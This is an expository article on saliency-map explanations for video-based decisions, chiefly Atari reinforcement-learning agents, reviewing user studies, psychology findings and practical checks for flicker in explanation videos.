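# Explaining decisions made from fast-changing video

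## Local explanations and decisions made from video

A local explanation describes why a system made one decision on one input, while a global explanation describes how the system behaves across many situations. The distinction matters most for systems built on neural networks, which turn an image into a decision through a long chain of learned calculations that people can't understand just by reading them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) applies the distinction to systems that act. For these systems, a local explanation covers one choice of action, and a global explanation covers the policy, the rule that links each situation to an action.

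When the input is an image, a local explanation is usually an attribution, a set of numbers giving how much each part of the input contributed to the decision. An attribution drawn over the image as highlighting is called a saliency map. In research on human vision, the same term refers to where people look, but here it refers only to what influenced the model. Researchers first made these maps for photographs, where each picture receives one label and the viewer has time to study the result. Viewers don't have that time when video changes quickly.

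### An agent that plays Ms. Pac-Man

In the Atari game Ms. Pac-Man, the player moves through a maze, eating pellets for points and avoiding ghosts. An agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. Huber, Weitz and colleagues trained several agents on this game and laid saliency maps over videos of the agents playing for a user study, in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior* (2020).

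Their agents receive the last four frames of the game as a stack, with each frame in grey and shrunk to 84 by 84 pixels. This stack is the state, the input for a single decision. One frame would not show which way a ghost is moving. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) explains that stacking frames lets the agent detect the direction of motion. The agent then picks one of nine joystick actions and repeats it for four frames before it picks again. Repeating actions is common with Atari games because it makes the learning problem simpler and the program faster.

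The study's videos ran at 30 frames a second. The agent chose an action every four frames, so it made 7.5 decisions a second, each applying for about 0.13 seconds. A state holds 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 pixel values, and the attribution assigns a number to each one, so the explanations for one second of play contain about 212,000 numbers. The Atari environment allows up to 60 steps a second, according to *A Comparison of learning algorithms on the Arcade Learning Environment* (2014), and at that speed the same agent would make 15 decisions a second.

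The timing of decisions also makes the maps awkward to display. Huber and colleagues describe agents whose states each consist of the four frames since the previous decision, so successive states share no frames. While the first three frames are on screen, the agent is still carrying out its previous action. Drawing each frame's map over that frame would therefore show the viewer evidence for a choice the agent had not yet made. The team instead showed each decision's map at the fourth frame and blended towards it over the first three.

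What the network computes from the state is a set of Q-values, one per action. A Q-value is the agent's estimate of the total future reward that follows from taking a given action in a given state:

$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots \mid S_t = s,\ A_t = a\right]$$

Here $R$ is the reward at each later step, $\gamma$ is a discount factor, usually a little below 1, that makes distant rewards count for less, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over possible outcomes. The agent takes the action with the highest value. A Q-value therefore reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is within it. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, found Q-values around 1 in some Ms. Pac-Man states and around 50 in others. A saliency map can therefore highlight the score display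 because it indicates how well the game is going, even though it has little bearing on whether to turn left.

### Three ways to compute a map

Gradient methods calculate how much the network's output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. They are quick because this calculation is an ordinary derivative, but they need access to the network's internals. Their maps can be hard to interpret, because the tiny pixel changes that affect the output most may not correspond to anything that could happen in the game.

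Perturbation methods alter part of the image, run the model again and compare the two outputs. They need only the model's inputs and outputs, so they work on any agent. Each saliency map takes many runs, however, and the result depends on the kind of alteration. On an Atari screen, a black patch more or less deletes an object because most backgrounds are black, while a grey square adds new edges.

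Relevance propagation divides a network's output, say a Q-value of 40, among the input pixels, working backward layer by layer. Each unit divides its share among the units that fed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit with a share of 6 received contributions of 2 and 1, it passes back 4 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixels' shares add up to 40. Huber and colleagues used a stricter variant for their Ms. Pac-Man videos. In most of the image-processing layers, the largest contributor receives the whole share (6 and 0 in the example). They chose this variant because the proportional version had highlighted nearly every object in the maze.

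### Blurring one patch at a time

In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018) designed a perturbation method to produce saliency videos of whole stretches of play. Their agents took in one 80-by-80-pixel frame at a time and kept information from earlier frames in an internal memory. Each agent produced a separate estimate of future reward and a score for every action, and a final step converted the scores into probabilities.

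The method starts from the newest frame, $I_t$, and a location $(i,j)$ in it. It makes a blurred copy of the frame, $B_t$, and mixes the copy into the original through a mask $M_{ij}$, a soft round spot that is strongest at the chosen location and fades out over several pixels. The smudged frame $I'_t$ is then

$$I'_t = M_{ij} \odot B_t + (1 - M_{ij}) \odot I_t$$

The symbol $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The blur is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 3 pixels, so each pixel of $B_t$ is a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The result is the original frame with one blurred area. If that area covers the ball in Pong, the ball is still there, but its position is uncertain.

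The agent then processes both versions, and the saliency of the location is the size of the difference:

$$S_\pi(t,i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left\lVert \pi_u(I_{1:t}) - \pi_u(I'_{1:t}) \right\rVert^2$$

$\pi_u$ is the list of action scores, $I_{1:t}$ is the sequence of frames so far, and $I'_{1:t}$ is the same sequence with the smudge. The saliency is half the sum of the squared differences between the two lists of scores. In an invented example, an agent scores left at 2.0, right at 1.0 and up at 0.5. Blurring a ghost changes the scores to 1.0, 1.8 and 0.5, so the agent would now go right, and the saliency is ½(1.0² + 0.8²) = 0.82. If blurring a distant pellet instead lowers the score for up from 0.5 to −0.9 and leaves the other two unchanged, the agent still goes left, but the saliency is ½(1.4²) = 0.98, so the pellet is highlighted more brightly than the ghost.

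To save computation, Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, so each map of an 80 by 80 frame needs 16 × 16 = 256 smudged copies. They enlarged the grid of scores to the size of the screen, added it to the picture in blue, and did the same in red for the estimate of future reward. They repeated this for every frame and played the maps in order to make the saliency video. An episode of 2,000 frames, the length they used, takes 512,000 smudged inputs.

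The formula blurs only the newest frame, leaving earlier frames and the agent's existing memory unchanged. The map therefore shows what the current frame adds to that memory, and an object can stay dark on it even when the decision depends on where the object was a moment earlier. In Pong, the maps showed a strong agent relying on little besides its own paddle as the ball approached. The paper suggests that the ball's path was predictable enough to need little attention in each frame, which is consistent with a map that does not show the role of memory. A separate test, which shrank the stored values by 1 per cent, found that memory mattered most just before the ball met the paddle. The paper calls this result preliminary because the agent may be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment. For an agent that takes four stacked frames as input, blurring the same spot in all four at once gives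 a single score, which does not show which frame mattered.

The method helped Greydanus and colleagues notice that several partly trained Ms. Pac-Man agents were tracking the corridors they had cleared instead of the ghosts. The researchers then looked at the reward and found that it was zero when a ghost caught the player, so the agents had little reason to learn to flee. They also tried the videos on 31 students, with some success.

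A map can look convincing and still be wrong about the model. Faithfulness, sometimes called fidelity, is how well an explanation matches what drives the model's decision. In their benchmark, Huber and colleagues tested it by scrambling the network's learned weights layer by layer, starting from the output, which should change a faithful map a great deal. The blurring method's maps depended only weakly on the output layer, the one closest to the decision, because the method's formula counts changes in all the actions, as the invented pellet example illustrates. When the team counted only changes in the chosen action, the dependence rose sharply.

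A second test hid the whole input and uncovered pixels in the order of the map's ranking, to see how fast the agent's original output came back. For the Ms. Pac-Man agent, the blurring method did slightly better than randomly generated maps in three versions of this test and worse in the fourth. All four differences were small compared with the variation between game states. When the Ms. Pac-Man team ran the scrambling test on the relevance propagation maps from their user study, they found that the maps reflected the network's last layers too little to distinguish one action from another.

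Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, examined how researchers use saliency maps. They collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency as evidence, and only three of the claims had further experimental support. They also tested a popular claim that agents in the game Breakout learn to aim the ball at a tunnel through the bricks. When they mirrored the bricks, the highlighting did not reappear on the mirrored tunnel. They recommend treating saliency maps as a source of hypotheses. That seems right for any single map, and more so for one seen for only an eighth of a second.

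### Agents, clip classifiers and video-language models

"Explaining a decision made from video" covers several different tasks. The Ms. Pac-Man agent makes a new decision at every step, and each action changes what it will see next. Its reasons may lie entirely outside the current state. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) gives the example of an agent that moves right because it picked up a blue key earlier and is now heading for the blue lock. A saliency map explains the move by the present state alone and leaves out the agent's goal or plan.

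A video classifier gives one label to a whole clip. *READ* (2026) presents maps for a model that takes in 16 frames and labels the clip, for instance "playing violin". *SoccerLens* (2026) does something similar for 30-second football clips, sampled at one frame a second. Each frame has its own map, but together the maps explain a single decision by showing how the evidence for it is spread over the clip. A difference between neighbouring maps may mean only that one moment provided more evidence than the next. The viewer also has time to compare the frames side by side. However, a label may rest on what objects look like or on how they move, and *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) objects that a standard saliency map merges the two.

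A video-language model takes a clip and a question and answers in text. The question determines which parts of the clip are relevant, so a different question about the same clip needs a different explanation. The model produces its answer one word or part of a word at a time. Each of these predictions could have its own map, so anyone explaining the answer has to decide whether to explain a single word or the whole answer.

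The agent is the hardest of these to follow, and the way studies present maps has tended to hide this. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that studies usually compute maps for a handful of decisions by one trained agent and inspect them by eye. A printed map is still, but in a running video the map may jump from one object to another between decisions while the scene hardly changes. Such a jump is flicker when no comparable change in the model's reasons accounts for it. Viewers cannot tell flicker from a real change by looking, because real changes can also be sudden. Greydanus and colleagues saw their Breakout agent switch into its tunnelling strategy within a single frame, and a faithful map has to switch with it.

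Even without flicker, the maps would be hard to follow because the agent makes decisions so quickly. A minute of Ms. Pac-Man contains 450 decisions. If every map were perfectly faithful and changed only when the agent's reasons did, the viewer would still have only 0.13 seconds to find the highlighted region, connect it with the action and be ready for the next one.

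## What viewers can and cannot follow

Huber and colleagues made their Ms. Pac-Man videos for an online experiment. It tested whether well-chosen clips of an agent's play help people understand the agent, and whether saliency maps laid over the clips help further.

In one study, researchers trained three agents with different rewards so that they would play differently. The first was rewarded for any increase in the game score. The second was rewarded only for eating power pills, the large pellets that let the player eat ghosts for a while. The third was rewarded for the ordinary game score but received a heavy penalty whenever a ghost caught it. Participants had to work out from short videos how each agent played and which agents played better.

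### How the team made the videos

Each video contained five clips, separated by one-second black screens. Each clip was centered on one decision and included the ten before it and the ten after, for a total of 21 decisions in 2.8 seconds of play. A whole video therefore lasted about 18 seconds, and the versions with highlighting showed maps for 105 decisions in that time.

In pilot tests, viewers complained that the videos flickered too much. This was partly because the Atari version of the game leaves some objects out of some frames to save computing power, so objects seemed to blink when the team played every frame in order. The team fixed this by giving each pixel the higher of its values in the current frame and the one before. An object missing from one frame then stayed visible, but the method introduced small errors, such as red pellets showing through blue ghosts.

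Blending each map into the next was a second measure against flicker, but the blended frames show mixtures that match no decision the agent made. The team also rescaled each decision's maps so that the strongest green highlight always had the value 1. Viewers could therefore compare brightness within a decision but not between decisions. They could pause at any time.

### Four groups and two tasks

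Two of the four groups watched ordinary clips, which the team drew at random from a recording of 10,000 decisions by each agent. Situations that were common in play were therefore common in the clips. The team made ten sets of these clips so that the result would not depend on a single random draw. The other two groups watched selected clips, which an algorithm picked because the agent's Q-values implied that the choice of action mattered there. For each kind of clip, one group saw the plain video and the other saw it with highlighting.

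Participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The 2021 journal version lists 133 people, in groups of 33, 33, 34 and 33, but the preprint that Huber and colleagues released in 2020 lists 134. The journal version also lists 402 answers to a question that each person answered three times, a total that seems to be based on the older figure. The test results are the same in both versions.

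Everyone read the rules, played the game and had to pass a quiz before going on. The groups with highlighting also read an explanation of saliency maps and took a quiz on it. Most participants had little technical background. When asked about their experience with AI, 78 said they knew it from the media and 14 said they did research on it. Participants earned $4, plus 10 cents for each correct answer.

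In the retrospection task, participants watched a video of one agent and described its strategy in writing. They also picked up to three objects that they thought mattered most to the agent from a list of six: Pac-Man, power pills, normal pills, ghosts, blue ghosts and cherries. Two of the researchers had set the scores in advance. A correct object earned one point, and an unrelated object lost one. An object connected with the reward that the agent did not focus on lost half a point. An independent coder sorted the written descriptions into 16 groups of ideas, such as avoiding ghosts. Each idea then gained a point, lost a point or scored zero, depending on the agent.

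In the comparison task, participants watched videos of two agents and chose the one they would like to play on their behalf. The right answer was the agent with the higher average game score in its recording. Each person made three comparisons, and someone guessing would get half right on average. The team excluded five people from the retrospection task and eleven from the comparison task because they seemed not to have watched the videos.

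### What the highlighting added

The table gives the average results. The object score is the total over all three agents.

| Clips | Highlighting | Object score | Correct comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 1.50 | 54% |
| Ordinary | Yes | 0.73 | 65% |
| Selected | No | 2.50 | 70% |
| Selected | Yes | 2.55 | 71% |

Selected clips helped viewers. Among people who saw no highlighting, they raised the object score by one point (p = 0.008) and increased the share of correct comparisons (p = 0.014). The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the clips had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Among people who saw highlighting, selected clips raised the object score even more (p = 0.00003), but the gain in correct comparisons could be due to chance (p = 0.180).

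The maps helped much less. With selected clips, adding the maps' highlighting barely changed the object score (p = 0.514). But each average is uncertain by a little over half a point in either direction, so a real benefit of half a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

With ordinary clips, people who saw highlighting scored half as high on objects as people who did not. The reported p-value of 0.965 appears to come from a one-sided test, since the results table labels each test with a direction and the published test statistics fit that reading. Such a test gives the probability of a result at least this favourable to highlighting if highlighting had no effect, so a value close to 1 means that the result went the wrong way. A test for harm would have given a p-value of about 0.035. Nobody predicted harm, so this is only a hint, but it is about as strong as any evidence in the study that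 favours highlighting.

Two results did favour the highlighting maps. For selected clips, the average score for written descriptions rose from 1.50 to 2.13 with the maps (p = 0.088). For ordinary clips, the share of correct comparisons rose from 54 to 65 per cent (p = 0.062). Huber and colleagues call both results marginally significant, but two-sided tests would roughly double the p-values. The study reports nine tests of the maps' effect, including four on people's satisfaction with the videos. Two of the nine p-values were below 0.1, and chance alone would produce about one.

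The gain in written descriptions also came mainly from people who wrote that the agent was attending to the area around Pac-Man. The scoring gave a point for that idea with every agent. A participant could earn it by reporting where the green was, without understanding the agent's strategy, while people who saw the plain videos had little reason to mention the area. It is also uncertain whether the answer deserved the point, since the paper acknowledges that nobody can yet establish what the agents' reasoning was.

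Most people explained their answers by referring to what the agent did, not to the highlighting. In the groups that saw the highlighting, fewer than a third of justifications mentioned the green areas during the retrospection task, and even fewer did during the comparisons.

### Was movement the problem?

Huber and colleagues suggest three reasons for the weak results. Maps in a moving video may be harder to follow than the still maps that earlier studies used, and participants were not used to reading saliency maps. The maps were also largely insensitive to which action the agent chose, as the scrambling test had shown.

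The experiment can't separate these explanations, because no group saw the same maps as stills. A direct test would show two groups the same decisions and maps for the same amount of time, with one group watching the video and the other looking at frozen frames. Without that comparison, it is a reasonable guess that movement made the maps too hard to follow.

The study offers little evidence that the highlighting was hard to keep track of. To illustrate the difficulty, the paper quotes a participant who found the green area hard to see and said it "needed to be bigger or more prominent", but that complaint is at least as much about size as about movement. Participants could also pause the video to get a still image, yet the groups with highlighting did not pause noticeably more often than the others. The movement may not have bothered them, or they may have given up on the highlighting. Pausing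 would not have worked very well anyway, because three in four frames contained a blend.

Earlier work with still maps doesn't point to movement as the main obstacle either. Huber and colleagues report that Anderson and colleagues found a similarly marginal benefit from saliency maps when people described an agent's strategy (p = 0.086). If movement were the main problem, still maps should have done clearly better than moving ones. But the two studies differ in too many other ways to settle the matter.

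The evidence for unfamiliarity is more specific. Some pilot participants thought an agent was good because the highlighting was spread over many areas, which they took to mean that it was considering more information, but the agent had not yet learned which information mattered. These viewers would make the same mistake with a still picture and plenty of time to study it.

Nineteen participants in the main study had taken an AI course or done AI research. In the comparison task, those who saw highlighting averaged 2.25 correct answers out of three with ordinary clips and 2.5 with selected ones. Those who saw selected clips without highlighting averaged 1.6. This difference is what one would expect if reading the highlighting is a skill, but it could easily be chance, because each group had only four or five of these participants and the team had not planned this analysis.

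The map's insensitivity to actions would be a problem even for a skilled viewer. If the map looks much the same whether the agent is about to turn left or right, a viewer who follows it perfectly still cannot tell from it why the agent turned left. A slower display could not add that information, though it might help with other questions, such as whether ghosts influence the agent's decisions at all.

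### A wrong cue that stays in one place

Greydanus and colleagues had a more encouraging result with saliency videos on an easier question, whether the maps could reveal that an agent plays well for the wrong reasons. To create such an agent, they added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame, which encoded the action that a strong expert agent would most probably choose. They then trained a new agent to imitate the expert. This agent could do well by reading the hints and ignoring the game. They trained a control agent the same way but gave its hint pixels random values, so it had to learn from the game itself.

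By the end of training, both kinds of agent scored at least as well as the human baseline, and the researchers could not tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps showed a clear difference between the two kinds in all three games the researchers tried.

In the user test, 31 students watched a hint-reading agent and a control agent play Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. They saw the plain videos, answered questions, and then saw the same videos with saliency maps. The table shows which agent they thought had the more robust strategy, with percentages converted to numbers of students.

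| Answer | Plain video | With saliency maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 11 | 18 |
| Hint-reading agent | 15 | 8 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

The students also said what visual information they thought each agent mainly used. After watching the plain video of the hint-reading agent, 21 students named the ball, while 21 named the hint pixels after watching the saliency video.

Chance or practice is unlikely to explain that second change, because viewers had little apparent reason to suspect the hint pixels without the highlighting. The change in judgements of robustness is harder to attribute to the saliency maps, because everyone saw the plain videos first and the saliency videos second, and no group watched the plain videos twice. Some students may have changed their minds because they had a second look, or because they took the extra display as a sign that they should. Even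 with the maps, 13 of the 31 students did not pick the control agent.

The students may have been able to use these maps partly because the hint pixels never moved. A viewer can notice that the same spot keeps lighting up without following every map. Suppose the highlighting covers the hint pixels in 80 per cent of a video's maps and a viewer takes in only three maps. The chance of seeing the hint highlighted at least once is 1 − 0.2³, or about 99 per cent. But if an important reason shows up in only one of the 105 maps in a Ms. Pac-Man video, a viewer who takes in three maps has a 3 in 105 chance of seeing it, or about 3 per cent.

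The Ms. Pac-Man results partly fit this account. The highlighting moved around the maze but mostly stayed near Pac-Man, which was the one thing people clearly learned from it. In both studies, viewers seem to have learned what was true of the highlighting for most of the video. Neither study gives good evidence that they learned why the agent made a particular decision.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of a fixed position, because the two experiments differed in many other ways. The Breakout students had only two agents to compare, and the wrong cue was an odd object with no proper role in the game, so they could spot the problem without understanding strategy. The experiments also used different saliency methods. A cleaner experiment would train an agent on hint pixels that moved every few frames and test whether viewers still noticed them. If they did, the cue's strangeness would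 explain the result better than its position.

### Searching a fast replay

Video can be hard to follow even without highlighting. In *Toward Foraging for Understanding of StarCraft Agents*, Penney, Dodge and colleagues (2017) studied how experienced players try to make sense of an agent in StarCraft II. In this game, two players simultaneously gather resources, build bases and fight with large armies across a map too big to inspect closely all at once. Professional players regularly take several hundred actions a minute.

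The study had 20 participants, who worked in pairs. All had at least ten hours' experience with StarCraft, and none studied computer science. Each pair watched a 16-minute replay and wrote down its key decision points, the events that were critical to the outcome. The pairs could move around the map, look up what each side was building, and pause, rewind or change the speed. The researchers told them that one player was an AI with some flaws. Both players were in fact human professionals, because the researchers could not find a suitable replay of an AI that played well enough. The participants saw no AI explanations, so the study is about how people follow fast decisions and relates only indirectly to how they read saliency maps.

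The pairs missed events that they considered important. Eight of the ten pairs listed expansions as important, the moments when a player builds a new base to collect more resources. The replay had eight expansions, and only one pair recorded all of them. Penney and colleagues traced nine of the omissions to a distraction, which in eight cases was soldiers fighting or moving as if they might fight. Five pairs missed the last expansion, when hundreds of objects and events could draw their attention, but some pairs also missed an early one, when the game had only 13 objects.

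Notes on scouting showed a similar pattern. Players send out scouts throughout a game to find out what the opponent is doing, and participants said scouting was important. Participants recorded scouting decisions in the first half of the replay but almost stopped once the fighting began, although the scouting continued. A missing note doesn't prove that nobody saw the event, since a pair might have noticed a scout without writing it down. The repeated expansions are better evidence that pairs missed events, because the pairs had already shown that they thought expansions were worth recording.

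Other omissions were deliberate. Three pairs mostly picked one thing to follow and ignored the rest. They barely moved backward or forward in time, and finished in 21 to 30 minutes. Participants also left one event to check on another. One turned away at the end of a battle to see what the player was building, because that player had just lost most of an army. The choice was sensible, but the participant may have missed other things in the aftermath of the battle.

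Pairs who tried to follow more took longer. On average, a pair spent nearly 34 minutes on the 16-minute replay, or 2.1 times its length. The fastest took 1.3 times its length and the slowest 3.8 times. These figures include pauses for writing notes, and pairs did some of the rewinding because the researchers wanted exact times for events. The pair that found all eight expansions needed 55 minutes. The slowest pair took 61 minutes, rewound repeatedly, and still missed some. One of its members said, "I can't keep track of all of it".

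Penney and colleagues describe these difficulties with information foraging theory, which compares people looking for information to animals looking for food. A forager weighs what a place is likely to offer against the effort of getting there. In StarCraft, most information is only a click or two away, but there are very many places to click, and what the viewer learned at one of them a minute ago may already be out of date. When interviewed about why they had moved to a particular place, participants gave general monitoring as the reason in 46 per cent of cases and updating something they already knew in another 21 per cent.

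The questions participants asked each other suggest a further difficulty for explanations. Of the 202 questions the researchers could classify, 148 were about what was happening or had happened, and only 21 asked why a player had or had not done something. Two talkative pairs asked more than two-thirds of all the questions, so the exact proportions may not mean much. The researchers also found this pattern in professional commentary on two other matches, where about half of the explanations answered "what" questions.

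A saliency map is meant to answer a "why" question, and viewers who are still working out what happened may not be ready for it. Participants asked about half of their "why" questions when they saw something unexpected or didn't see something they expected. This suggests that viewers would welcome explanations more at surprising moments than at every decision. Constant highlighting could even distract viewers, as the fighting did, because the bright area jumps around. Penney and colleagues did not test this.

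### Holding vanished material in mind

Research on memory and learning helps explain why these displays are demanding, although most of it used simple laboratory pictures or teaching materials. In *The Capacity of Visual Working Memory for Features and Conjunctions* (1997), Steven Luck and Edward Vogel briefly showed people a set of coloured squares, left the screen blank for about a second, and then showed a second set that was either identical or had one colour changed. People could almost always tell whether the sets matched when there were up to three squares, but they made more mistakes as the number rose. Working memory, which holds information while a person is using it, seems to keep only three or four such simple objects.

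Ms. Pac-Man has four ghosts as well as the player's own figure, so the game alone can fill a viewer's working memory. A viewer who loses track of a ghost can look again because it is still on the screen, but the previous saliency map is gone. To tell whether the highlight has moved from a ghost to a pellet, the viewer must remember the old map while looking at the new one and following the game.

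Educational psychologists call the resulting loss the transient information effect. People learn less when material disappears before they have finished with it, because they must hold it in mind while taking in what comes next. Wayne Leahy and John Sweller demonstrated this in *Cognitive Load Theory, Modality of Presentation and the Transient Information Effect* (2011), in which schoolchildren learned from a diagram with either spoken or written statements. The children learned better from written statements, which they could reread, when the statements were long and complex, but better from spoken ones when the statements were short enough to remember.

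If that carries over to saliency videos, the number of maps a viewer must compare should matter more than movement itself. A viewer who only wants to know where the highlighting usually falls can forget each map after seeing it, but one who wants to know why the agent changed direction has to remember at least two. This would fit the pattern in the Breakout and Ms. Pac-Man studies, but neither varied how much viewers had to remember.

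Split attention, a separate difficulty, arises when people must combine information that appears in different places. In *The Split-Attention Effect as a Factor in the Design of Instruction* (1992), Paul Chandler and John Sweller found that learners did better with integrated materials than with materials that made them search back and forth. Laying a saliency map over the game similarly saves the viewer from matching up two separate pictures. But it only partly solves the problem, because the highlight may be on one side of the maze while a ghost approaches on the other, and the viewer has to connect both with a movement that Pac-Man is only just starting to make.

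Stills are not always better than animations. *Instructional Animation Versus Static Pictures*, a 2007 meta-analysis of 26 studies by Tim Höffler and Detlev Leutner, found a modest average advantage for animation, which was largest when people were learning how to carry out a physical procedure. Barbara Tversky, Julie Morrison and Mireille Betrancourt were less favourable in their 2002 review, *Animation: Can It Facilitate?* They argued that where animations had seemed to teach better, they had often contained more information than the stills or had let learners interact with them. They also observed that many animations are too complex or too fast to take in accurately.

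These findings are easier to reconcile when the movement is part of what people need to learn. A video shows someone how to tie a knot better than a photograph of the finished knot does. In Ms. Pac-Man, viewers can see from the ghosts' movement which of them is a threat, and a single still would lose that information. Some of the highlighting's movement, by contrast, reflects a change in what influenced the agent, but some may be flicker or the result of blending, so freezing the highlighting could remove useful information or just noise.

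None of these psychology experiments used AI explanations, so we can only predict that their results apply to saliency videos. They do suggest that a trial comparing moving saliency maps with still ones should keep the game's motion visible in both. Otherwise, people might do worse with the still maps because they couldn't see where the ghosts were going, even if the highlighting was easier to read.

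## Tracing a change in the explanation to its cause

In a Ms. Pac-Man video, the highlighting might cover a ghost at one decision and a pellet at the next, 0.13 seconds later, although the picture has hardly changed. The agent may have stopped responding to the ghost. But the highlighting can also jump because of how the software drew it, because the method relies on random samples, because the highlighting now explains a different action, because an object moved, or because of something in earlier frames that the highlighting leaves out.

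Researchers can usually tell these causes apart afterwards if they have saved the agent's input at each decision, its scores for all the actions, the unscaled numbers behind each map and any memory the agent was carrying. The checks come from separate lines of research, and no study seems to have applied all of them to the same jump. It makes sense to run the easiest checks first, because testing whether the agent's reasons changed requires altering the game, which is wasted effort if the jump came from the colour scale.

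### Redraw both maps on one scale

Drawing software often rescales each map separately so that its strongest point is fully bright, whatever that point's score. Suppose the ghost scores 0.9 at the first decision and 0.05 at the second, while the pellet scores 0.1 both times. With separate scaling, the pellet goes from 11 per cent brightness to full brightness even though its score hasn't changed. On a shared scale, the ghost goes almost dark and the pellet stays faint. A viewer of the separately scaled maps would think the pellet had become important, when the ghost had stopped mattering and nothing had replaced it.

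In games, Q-values vary so much between states that a shared scale suited to the high-value states may leave the maps for other states almost black. Printing each map's peak value beside the picture avoids this problem.

Rescaling can distort measurements too. *A Quantitative Evaluation Framework for Temporal Explainability in Echocardiographic Video Segmentation* (2026), which compares maps across ultrasound videos of the heart, treats the top 20 per cent of normalised values as the highlighted region. This method selects a region even in a frame whose map is nearly flat.

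Timing is the other display problem. A map drawn while the agent repeats an action either explains an earlier choice or blends two maps, so only maps from frames on which the agent chose an action are worth comparing.

### Run the method again on the same frame

Several popular methods depend on random sampling. LIME divides the picture into superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike, and blanks out random combinations of them. It then fits a weighted sum that predicts the model's output from the patches still present, and the weights become the explanation. RISE lays random masks over the picture and gives each pixel roughly the average output across the masks that left it visible. SHAP estimates how much each input changes the output, on average, when it is added to different combinations of the others, and it usually has to sample those combinations.

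*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Whang and Stoyanovich, 2026) reports that rerunning SHAP on the same model and input can produce substantially different explanations, even when the prediction is identical. Better sampling did not remove the disagreements about which inputs ranked highest. The paper advises treating a single run as one draw from a distribution.

To use this as a check, a researcher needs a number for how well the runs agree. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) computes one for LIME by running it $R$ times on one image and averaging the agreement over all pairs of runs:

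$$\text{Consistency} = \frac{2}{R(R-1)} \sum_{1 \le a < b \le R} \rho_s\left(\xi^{(a)}, \xi^{(b)}\right)$$

Here $\xi^{(a)}$ is the list of scores that run $a$ gives to the superpixels. Spearman's rank correlation, $\rho_s$, is 1 when two runs put the superpixels in the same order and close to 0 when the orders are unrelated. Five runs give ten pairs.

The same correlation can then compare runs on the frame before a jump with runs on the frame after it. If runs on a single frame correlate at 0.9 and runs on different frames at only 0.4, sampling can't account for the jump. If runs on a single frame correlate at only 0.45, the jump is about as large as the difference between any two runs on the same frame. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) calls this variation between runs a seed-noise floor. LIME normally draws new superpixels for each frame, so their borders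 can jump too. For this comparison, both frames must use the same superpixels, or the two lists will refer to different patches.

Five runs may be enough to estimate an explainer's stability. In *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026), stability estimates for LIME and SHAP changed little with the number of runs, though using only five mildly distorted them on one dataset. This evidence comes from tabular data, so a video study should confirm it before relying on it.

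Rerunning the explanation for a whole video would be slow. Huber and colleagues needed about five seconds to make a RISE map with 3,000 masks in their benchmark of map methods on Atari agents. At that speed, five runs on each of two frames would take about 50 seconds, but five runs on every decision in a minute of Ms. Pac-Man would take over three hours.

### Add noise too faint to see

The blurring method of Greydanus and colleagues and plain gradient methods use no random samples, so rerunning them on the same frame always gives the same map. Their maps may still change a lot between frames that look identical.

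*eXIAA* (2025) shows this with photographs from ImageNet, a large collection used to train and test image classifiers. Its attack makes small changes to the photographs that alter the maps from three attribution methods. Except at the highest settings, the classifier's confidence in its original answer changed by less than 5 per cent on average.

Part of the reason lies in how these networks calculate. Many use ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are enough to show the effect:

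$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) = \max(x_1, x_2)$$

If $x_1$ is 2.01 and $x_2$ is 2.00, the output is 2.01 and a gradient method assigns all the importance to $x_1$. If the two values are swapped, the output is still 2.01, but all the importance moves to $x_2$. A real network has a huge number of such switching points. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises earlier work by Ghorbani and colleagues and by Dombrowski and colleagues, who exploited this geometry to find tiny changes to an image that greatly altered gradient-based maps but left the prediction almost the same.

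Those attacks search for the most damaging change, but the next frame of a video isn't chosen that way, so ordinary noise is a better guide to flicker. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) tested typical disturbances instead of worst cases on brain recordings, movement sensor data, electricity demand and small photographs. They report widespread instability in gradient-based and SHAP-style methods, even without an attacker.

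The check is to make, say, 20 copies of one frame, add different faint random noise to each, compute a map for each copy, and see whether these maps differ as much as the maps before and after the original jump. The noise should resemble what the system normally receives. A car's camera constantly produces random noise, but an Atari emulator doesn't, and an agent that has never received such noise may react to it unusually.

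The agent's Q-values need to be recorded along with the maps. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) objects to judging attributions only by small input changes, because these also test the network's stability, and proposes a measure that accounts for how similar the outputs are. If faint noise changes the Q-values considerably, a faithful map should change too, and the fault is in the agent.

### Explain the same action both times

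A map usually explains the action with the highest score. Suppose "left" scores 2.01 and "up-left" scores 2.00, and at the next decision the order reverses. In a horizontal corridor, both actions may move Pac-Man left, so his movement doesn't change, but the map now explains a different output of the network.

Computing maps for both actions at both decisions can show whether the jump came from the switch between actions. It did if each action's maps match across the two decisions but the maps for "left" differ from those for "up-left". The display can then keep to one action, or treat both as "go left".

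Near-ties of this kind are more common with agents than with image classifiers, according to *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (Zuo, Khan and colleagues, 2024). A well-trained classifier gives most wrong labels a probability close to zero, while an agent's rejected actions can be only slightly less probable than the chosen one. The paper's method, VisionMask, trains a second network to produce a separate map for every action, so the comparison needs no extra runs.

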